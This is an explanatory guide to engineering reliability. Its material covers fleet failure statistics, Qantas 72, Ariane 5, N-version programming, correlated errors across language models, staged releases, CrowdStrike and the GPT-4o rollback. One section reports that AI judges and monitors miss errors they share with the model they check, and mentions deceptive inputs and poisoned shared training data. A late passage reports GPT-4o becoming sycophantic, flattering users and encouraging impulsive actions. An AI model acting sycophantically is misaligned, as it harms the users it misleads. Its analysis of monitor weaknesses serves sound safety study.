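|---|---|---|
| Expected number of aircraft failures | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Chance of no failures in ten years | About 1 in 10³⁸ | 92 per cent |
| Aircraft lost when a failure occurs | Almost always one | All 1,000 |

The fleet that fails together will probably go ten years, or 87.6 million aircraft hours, without a failure. The 3/T rule then gives an upper bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 29 times lower than the true rate. This bound is wrong because it counts 1,000 aircraft as 1,000 separate tests, although the trigger reaches either all of them or none. The record contains only 87,600 independent hours, so the correct bound is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is well above the true rate.

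An airline can cope with separate failures by keeping a few spare aircraft and repairing faults as they occur, but spares of the same design are useless when the whole fleet fails at once.

An approver also can't easily establish by observation that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often. A test lasting 100 years would still probably end without a joint failure, and the approver would be tempted to conclude that the programs fail independently.

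### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling.

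The aircraft had three sensor units that supplied its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The flight-control computers normally used the average of the first two values and compared all three to detect errors. If one of the first two values suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next values without checking whether the fault had gone away.

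This worked for a single false value, or spike. On flight 72, one sensor unit sent a long series of spikes. The computers filtered out almost all of them, but one spike was present 1.2 seconds after the start of another, just as the computers were returning to normal operation. That spike showed an angle of 50.6°. The computers used an average value of 26° and pushed the nose down to prevent what looked like a stall. Having three sensor units did not prevent this, because the mistake was in the software that combined their values.

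All A330s and A340s had this weakness from the time the types entered service in 1992. According to the ATSB, the accident was the only known case of such a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic. The certification guidance for that class allows a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the observed rate was acceptable. The ATSB nevertheless considered the fault very undesirable, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

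The observed rate is uncertain because it is based on a single event. After one failure, the 95 per cent upper bound is 4.74/T rather than 3/T, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour here, slightly above the permitted range. The record is consistent with the requirement but too short to show with 95 per cent confidence that the aircraft met it.

The risk also depended strongly on whether a sensor unit was sending spikes, which the average does not show. ATSB investigators knew of only three occasions on which this model of unit had produced such spikes in more than 128 million hours of operation, and one of them led to the pitch-downs on flight 72. So q was practically zero while the units worked normally, and perhaps as high as one in three for a flight on which a unit began to send spikes. Three cases are far too few to estimate that second value well, but it was clearly much higher than the average.

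Two of the three occasions involved the same sensor unit on the same aircraft. The ATSB thought that probably only a few units were susceptible. If so, most of the 128 million hours came from units that would almost never have produced the trigger. If a later batch had contained more susceptible units, pitch-downs would have become more frequent even with the same flight-control software.

In the earlier event on that aircraft, in September 2006, spurious stall warnings occurred over 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. Probably no two spikes had the interval and size needed to expose the fault in the flight-control software. The event could easily have given false reassurance that the software could cope with a badly faulty sensor unit.

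Tests missed the fault because nobody knew the sensor unit could fail in this way. The manufacturer's analysis of possible failures did not include the spikes, and experience with older units was of limited use because the model was new, so test engineers had no particular reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

### When fleet statistics work

Fleet hours are good evidence when the trigger affects units independently and future conditions resemble those already recorded. Particle strikes outside radiation storms usually meet both requirements. The spikes behind the Qantas accident roughly met them too, since they affected one aircraft at a time, but the estimate would become unreliable if the sensor units changed.

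A large fleet is especially useful for finding rare faults of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Waiting for such a fault to appear in a laboratory would take too long, but 10,000 copies running continuously under varied conditions would encounter each one twice a year on average. Engineers could then correct the fault in the whole fleet, provided the first few failures did no serious harm.

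The user, as well as the program, affects whether future conditions resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so engineers could not adjust a failure rate measured at one site for use at another.

The assumptions may still be reasonable for a system that changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) models self-driving cars as having the same probability of failure on every mile, with each mile independent of the rest. Software that learns from data may change during the test, but the paper suggests that a constant rate could still be a useful first approximation if separate safety systems, which do not use machine learning, keep the car's overall failure rate low and stable. The statistical argument then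 depends on those safety systems, so an approver would need evidence about them too.

### What "proven in use" can add

Suppliers sometimes argue that software is "proven in use", meaning that its long record elsewhere is evidence that it will be safe in a new application. A stronger version of the argument combines that record with evidence that the program has no faults. A program with no faults has a failure rate of zero however long it runs, but the 3/T rule cannot express this because it always leaves room for a positive failure rate.

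Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed a Bayesian way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before seeing the record, that a program is fault-free. If it is faulty, it fails on each run with an unknown probability y. After k successful runs, the probability that the next k will also succeed is:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − y)²ᵏ] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − y)ᵏ].

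In conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious assessor uses the value of y that makes this probability lowest. That value is moderate, because a very unreliable program would already have failed and a very reliable one is unlikely to fail soon. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for such worst cases. In this simple case, the solution gives a probability of at least 83 per cent if θ is 50 per cent, and at least 97 per cent if θ is 90 per cent. For the assessor with no prior knowledge, the probability was only 50 per cent.

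The advantage is even greater over a long future, because the probability that the program completes all its future runs without failing never falls below θ, however many there are. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a program is fault-free can therefore be at least 90 per cent sure that it will never fail. Testing alone could not support nearly that much confidence, but there is still up to a 10 per cent chance that every copy has the same fault.

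The assessor also has to justify the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. For an assessor who begins with no opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

If a development method has succeeded on eight projects out of eight, the estimated chance that it will succeed on the next is 90 per cent. Success in this analysis means that the product meets its very demanding reliability target, which is hard to check. Even the 90 per cent estimate is optimistic, because the projects may differ in ways that matter and there is little evidence that most methods have achieved such reliability.

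A clean record is no evidence against a fault if a faulty program would have produced the same record. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the software in the imaginary fleet contains a timer fault that appears only after 120 days. The fleet has never met that condition, so a faulty program would have passed every one of the 8.76 million hours, just as a fault-free one would. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fault is therefore still 20 per cent.

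Clustered failures cause a related problem. Salako and Zhao (2022) argue in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independent runs can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because a program with an unacceptable failure rate may be very likely to pass a long test. Suppose a program fails on 1 per cent of its runs overall, but once it starts failing, it continues for 10,000 runs on average. It has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100,000 consecutive runs without a failure, compared with practically zero if its runs were independent.

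In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow the assessor to doubt that the runs are independent. They found that more successful tests can eventually reduce confidence in the program. An extremely long run of successes can become easier to explain by clustering than by a low, independent failure rate, and the successes then no longer show that failures are rare. Unless the assessor has enough confidence beforehand to avoid this, the testing is futile. Salako and Zhao also identify cases where assuming independence still supports cautious claims.

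A "conservative" result is therefore not always safe to rely on. Salako and Muhammad stress that a result is conservative only for a particular claim, set of beliefs and statistical model. If the model assumes that runs are independent, even its most pessimistic failure rate depends on that assumption, and earlier work they cite shows that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

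Applying a record of safe operation to a new version or a new environment requires a further assumption. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using safe operation before a change as evidence about the changed software when there is reason to believe the change improved it. Other methods reviewed by Salako and Zhao require evidence that the software is no more likely to fail in its new setting than in the old one. The software that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4 was more likely to fail in its new setting, and more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem.

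## Decide whether backups must run different software

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference units to measure its attitude and motion, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. The backup stopped first. The active unit stopped for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

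### Two healthy units that switched themselves off

Each unit had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which rose much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, the rocket the software came from. Seven variables in the program could overflow this way. To stay within a limit they had set on the computer's workload, the developers had protected only four of them, believing that the other three could never get too large. The calculation was useful only for aligning the unit before lift-off, but an Ariane 4 requirement kept it running for about 40 seconds afterwards.

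The overflow would not have destroyed the rocket if the units had kept running. Their specification told them to shut down the processor after any such error, which makes sense when a chip has broken and a healthy backup can take over. In this case, the rule shut down what the Board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits.

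A separately written program in the backup might have saved the flight, since another team could have protected the conversion or stored the number in a larger format. But both teams would have worked from the same specification, which left out the Ariane 5 trajectory and required both the continued alignment and the shutdown. The Board pointed to remedies that take less work than a second program. The units could have kept supplying their best estimate of the rocket's attitude, and a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault. An approver should look for such remedies before asking for a second program.

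### What Airbus and Boeing chose

Dissimilar redundancy means using backups with differently designed hardware or software, so that they are less likely to share a fault. In N-version programming, one form of this, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs or takes a majority vote.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe an early use of multi-version programming on the Airbus A310. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing for take-off and landing. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely by following backup procedures.

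The Airbus A320's main flight controls use two elevator-aileron computers and three spoiler-elevator computers, and the two types differ in both hardware and software. Either type can move the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch. Each computer has a command channel, which sends the orders, and a monitoring channel, which checks them and can disable the computer. A mistake in the elevator-aileron software, the subject of the 2025 recall, should therefore leave the spoiler-elevator computers working.

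Boeing chose differently for the 777, which has three primary flight computers with three computing lanes each. The lanes share the same source code but use different processors and different compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions). This protects against a defect in one make of chip or one compiler, but not against a mistake in the source code. Boeing relies on development assurance to find such mistakes, and on a simpler direct mode that bypasses the three computers.

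The two designs reflect different judgements about how much a second program is worth. Its value depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same input.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately from one specification and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

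Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, more than one program would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The researchers rejected independence at the 99 per cent level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

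Shared faults often came from the same misunderstanding of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie in a straight line. In one pair of programs with this fault, one failed 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so working in separate places did not prevent them.

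A second program was still worth having. The published failure counts imply that a single program failed on average 702 times in a million, and that a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times in a million. The second program therefore made failure about 50 times less likely. If the programs had failed independently, as multiplying their failure rates assumes, a pair would have failed together only about 0.4 times in a million, an improvement of nearly 2,000 times.

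### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes each objection.

The critics said that the students had followed no proper development method and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own work before the acceptance tests, and that the finished programs failed less often than those in the critics' published experiments. They agreed that the process fell short of what life-critical software needs. Using students is a real limitation, but all these experiments did so, and one of the most experienced programmers in the study wrote a program that shared several faults with other versions.

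The critics also pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with six programs, each in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that a count of identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

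One critic also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted a three-program system as failed whenever two programs were wrong, but the critic argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the two make similar errors, because a voter would notice if their outputs disagreed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on the system's function. An aircraft's flaps can stop where they are, and Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs and turned the signals red when they disagreed. For these systems, detecting an error is nearly as good as avoiding it, but an aircraft's pitch control has to keep working.

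The best answer to the critics came when a NASA-led group that included one of them repeated the experiment. It tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that the programs did not fail independently. Voting among three programs was still useful, reducing the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics behind such results. Their central idea is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. θ is close to zero for easy inputs and much higher for inputs that many programmers get wrong.

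Suppose that two teams work without any contact. On a given input x, their programs both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (mean θ)² + variance of θ.

This formula has the same form as the one for identical copies, but q(x) describes a single program, while θ(x) is an average over all the programs that teams might have written. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams never communicated.

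Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that nobody ever gets the rest wrong. Then:

mean θ = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

independence: 0.001² = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The probability that both programs fail is 100 times what it would be if their failures were independent. If the first program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second program has a 10 per cent chance of failing rather than 0.1 per cent.

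Two copies of one program would do worse still. If the fault is one that the same input always triggers, both copies fail on 1 input in 1,000, so in this example a separately written backup makes a complete failure ten times less likely. A majority vote among three separate programs helps less, because any two of them can outvote the third:

0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600.

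These are averages over all the programs that might have been written, and a particular pair could do much better or worse.

Testing can change how alike the programs are. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines the risk that they become less diverse as they get more reliable. If both teams use the same tests, for example, the faults left in both programs are the ones those tests miss. Knight and Leveson cite another experiment, with eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

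### Making the programs differ on purpose

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so each method has its own difficulty, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (mean θ_A × mean θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

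The example can show how different the methods have to be. Each method again has trouble with 1 per cent of inputs, and θ is 0.1 for those inputs, but the two sets of hard inputs may overlap only partly.

| Share of one method's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Probability that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
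| 1 per cent | 1 in a million (the same as independence) |
| None | 0 |

If two methods share half of their hard inputs, the risk of a joint failure is only halved. To match independence, the overlap must be as small as chance would make it, which is hard to achieve with two programs that do the same job. Using a different programming language will not help a programmer who has misunderstood the geometry. Using a different algorithm, or a different physical measurement as the input, is more likely to help because it changes which inputs are hard.

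### When AI systems write the versions

Cost was always the main practical obstacle to giving backups different software. N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Language models can now write extra versions cheaply, and researchers have begun to test whether those versions fail independently.

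*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents worked from the same specification and wrote 69 programs, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. More than one program failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

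| | Knight and Leveson, 27 student programs | Ron and colleagues, 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one program, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which more than one program failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independence | About 127 | About 115 |
| Average failures after a vote among three, per million inputs | About 40 | 131 |

The last row shows that voting made the students' programs about 18 times more reliable but the AI-written programs only three times, even though the AI-written programs look closer to independent when judged by the number of inputs with joint failures. Voting helped them less because when AI-written programs failed together, many of them did so at once. On an average input with a joint failure, failed programs would have formed the majority in about 30 per cent of all possible trios, compared with about 3 per cent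 for the students' programs. An approver who counts joint failures without checking how many programs each one involves would miss this.

Ron and colleagues are more favourable, and call their results strong evidence that the technique is useful. They point out that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. This is encouraging, but a trio with two faultless programs never fails, however bad the third is, so part of the success may come from good individual programs. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

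In a broader study with similar results, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five, that share fell to 24 per cent. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made little difference. Joint failures were more pronounced on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

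### Different AI models, similar mistakes

The same question arises when an AI model answers questions or makes decisions itself and a developer wants another model as a backup. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

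Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying from two suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee two independent models. Similarly, different makes of aircraft turned out to carry the same Collins receivers.

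A high rate of shared mistakes limits what voting can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's score, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but if the questions have four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on about 98.7 per cent.

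Researchers disagree about whether better models are more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

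(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The similarity score is 0 if the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree with complete confidence. Without this correction for accuracy, two very accurate models would look alike because both are usually right.

In the programming study, however, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, often including a tempting one. All three studies also mostly used models that developers have since replaced. An approver should therefore measure how often the particular models fail together on the particular task, rather than rely on either trend.

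Such measurements normally require questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to screen candidates using only their outputs. The method compresses two models' outputs together and separately, then compares the sizes, because shared patterns make the combined file smaller. Across 38 models, pairs with less in common by this measure had fewer joint failures, even after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. A developer could use the method to choose which pairs to test, but would still need to test them.

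### Using one model to check another

Developers also use AI models to judge or monitor the output of other models. The checking model acts as a backup, because an error causes harm only if the first model makes it and the checker lets it through.

Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of four-option questions wrong. The checker answers each question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If the checker is also wrong on 10 per cent of questions, independently, it approves a wrong answer in:

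0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 0.33 per cent of cases.

Now suppose that the checker is wrong on 40 per cent of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and that the two then agree 60 per cent of the time, as in the study of 71 models:

0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4 per cent of cases.

The 40 per cent figure is hypothetical, but it shows how a checker with the same overall accuracy could miss seven times as many errors.

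Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers as the standard for marking other models. It overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own provider, because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It also marked correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken, so it underrated more accurate models.

Goel and colleagues tested whether choosing a judge from outside the model's own family solves the problem. Nine judge models marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51 against 41 per cent). The bias also extended beyond model families, as all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes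 resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between this similarity and the marks were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and that nobody has yet shown that making a judge less similar would remove the bias. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, whereas a monitor usually has to assess long text or actions. A similar model may still be an adequate checker for some tasks where checking is much easier than producing an answer, such as writing a program that can be run against tests.

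*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers AI models that write, defend and test software, recommends a checker from a different model family but warns that this has limits. An input designed to deceive one model may deceive others, and an attacker may have corrupted training data that several of them share. Every model also judges the work against a specification that it did not write. The paper adds that developers must measure independence again whenever they update a model, because two models that once made different mistakes may start making the same ones.

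### What diversity costs

A second version of the software can be expensive to approve even if its code is cheap to write. Each version needs its own tests and reviews, and each change in the requirements has to be made in all of them. Testing the versions against each other cannot find a mistake that both contain, which is the kind a backup can't protect against. Advocates of N-version programming have nevertheless hoped to save money this way, by treating agreement as proof that both versions are right.

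Comparing the outputs is also hard, because two correct programs may round their numbers differently or finish at slightly different times. The system therefore has to allow some disagreement. If the allowance is too small, the system will disconnect healthy channels, and if it is too large, the system will let errors through. To avoid false disagreements, Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers, so every version shared that code.

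The channels usually also share the logic that selects between them, and a mistake in it can make all of them useless, as on Qantas flight 72. Suppose one program fails on 1 input in 1,000, adding a different backup reduces this to 1 in 10,000, and the new selection logic fails on 1 input in 1,000. The whole system then fails slightly more often than the single program did. Selection logic should therefore be simple enough for engineers to test almost completely.

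No one has settled whether the money spent on N-version programming would achieve more if spent on other methods, such as more thorough testing or formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, they knew of only one university experiment that had made such a comparison.

### How much credit to give a different backup

A backup that runs different software is easiest to justify when one software fault could cause a catastrophe and the function cannot safely stop. If the function can safely stop, running two different programs and comparing their outputs may be enough, because the system only needs to detect a disagreement. If it has to continue, a simpler backup with fewer features is often better than a second full version, because it has fewer places for mistakes and its designers are less likely to face the same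 difficult cases. If the likely faults are hard to reproduce and a restart clears them, identical backups may be adequate.

Whatever the design, the approver should not multiply the two failure rates. Tests cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, find arguments from judgement too weak to replace them. The student programs give an idea of the size of the error. When one of them failed, a second failed on the same input about 2 per cent of the time. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would, at that rate, fail together about once in:

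10,000 ÷ 0.02 = 500,000 hours,

rather than once in 100 million. The 2 per cent comes from one small problem and may be far too high or too low for another, so a safety case needs its own measurement, with particular attention to difficult inputs.

Even when the backups in an aircraft run different software, every aircraft of the type carries the same set of programs, so an update to any one program can still put a new fault into the whole fleet.

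## Release changes without exposing every copy at once

An update replaces a program that has a service record with one that has none. If every unit receives the update on the same day, any new fault reaches the whole fleet before anyone has seen it cause a failure. The A320 recall of November 2025 concerned such an update, version L104 of the elevator-aileron software. A staged release limits the damage by giving the change to a small share of units first and to the rest only if no fault appears. Its planners must decide which units get the change first, how long to run them before continuing, what to measure, and how to return every unit to the old version (a rollback).

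### What a one-day trial can detect

Suppose a developer has a million units and gives an update to 1 per cent of them for one day. The trial yields:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 day = 10,000 unit-days.

If a new fault causes failures at random, at a rate of λ per unit-day, the probability of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 unit-days is 1 − e^(−10,000λ). By the 3/T rule, this reaches 95 per cent when λ is about 3 in 10,000. Rarer faults will often go undetected, and a large enough fleet will then have failures every day.

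| Failures per unit-day | Chance that the trial sees at least one | Failures per day once all the units have the update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 95 per cent | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63 per cent | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 per cent | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 per cent | 1 |

A second stage catches much of what the first one misses. If the update then goes to 10 per cent of the units for a day, a fault with a rate of 1 in 10,000 should cause about ten failures while the other 90 per cent still run the old version.

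The table assumes that the old version never failed. Suppose instead that units already crashed about once every 100 unit-days. The trial would then record about 100 crashes, give or take 10, even without a new fault, and three more would not stand out. The update would have to add about 36 crashes for the trial to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the fault, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The detection limit is therefore 12 times as high, even if the developer knows the usual crash rate exactly.

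A trial of any size will miss a fault that nothing triggers during the trial, such as one that depends on a timer longer than the trial or a date that has not yet arrived. Running 40 units for 250 days would give the same 10,000 unit-days and would be long enough to expose the 787's generator-control fault. But this would delay the release by eight months, and 40 units would receive few unusual inputs.

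The choice of units also matters. If 1,000 of the million units have an uncommon configuration, a random sample of 1 per cent will include about ten of them, but a trial among the developer's own staff may include none.

### The CrowdStrike crash

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. Part of it, the sensor, runs in the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. Between sensor releases, CrowdStrike sends out content files that describe new patterns to look for. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that these files contain configuration data rather than code.

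CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a latent fault in a sensor version released in February 2024. One type of pattern was defined with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as a pattern accepted anything in the 21st field, because the sensor then did not read the missing value. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in that field, and so did the four patterns CrowdStrike released in March and April.

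On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file with a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st field. The file had passed the company's checking program, which was also written for a sensor with 21 values. The sensors had fewer, so they read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024). That is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute.

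The company already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these precautions did not apply to content files, so a customer who had kept an older sensor still received the faulty file if that sensor was version 7.11 or later.

Even a tiny first stage would probably have caught the fault, because a computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity. A hundred computers running for an hour might have been enough. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing each content file to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

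Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. GeekWire reported that repairing a crashed machine meant starting it in safe mode and deleting the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that this had to be done by hand on each computer unless an organisation could automate it. It took until 29 July to bring about 99 per cent of the Windows sensors back online. A rollback plan therefore needs a way to restore units that can no longer receive instructions, such as a separate start-up program that reloads the previous version after several failed starts.

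### How aviation handles a change

Aviation relies more on work done before the first aircraft receives an update. In a change-impact analysis, engineers trace which requirements, code, data and interfaces a change could affect, including indirectly through timing or shared memory. They then repeat the tests and reviews for those parts and check that other functions still work.

Such an analysis might well have caught the CrowdStrike fault, because the July file made the sensor read the 21st field, which no earlier file had used. CrowdStrike had instead relied partly on the March stress test and the success of the four earlier patterns, but those successes were no evidence about that field.

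Airlines also tend to adopt changes slowly. A manufacturer describes a modification in a service bulletin, and each airline usually fits the work into its own maintenance schedule unless an authority sets a deadline. If airlines installed an update evenly over a year and then left each aircraft powered without a break, a 22-day timer fault in the update would cause its first failure when only 6 per cent of the fleet had the new software. With a 248-day timer, 68 per cent of the fleet would have it by the first failure.

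Slow adoption works as a staged release only if someone collects reports from the first aircraft and can stop further installations. It also leaves different versions in service at the same time. If three programs each have two versions, there are eight possible combinations, and a fault may appear in only one of them, as the blank screens on the 737 did.

A change-impact analysis can narrow down the tests for an ordinary program because engineers can often show that a change to one part doesn't affect another. It can't narrow them down in the same way for an AI model, because further training adjusts weights that the model uses for many tasks. A change intended to affect the model's tone may also affect its accuracy.

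### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

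The offline tests, in which the model answers prepared questions, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one. The small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

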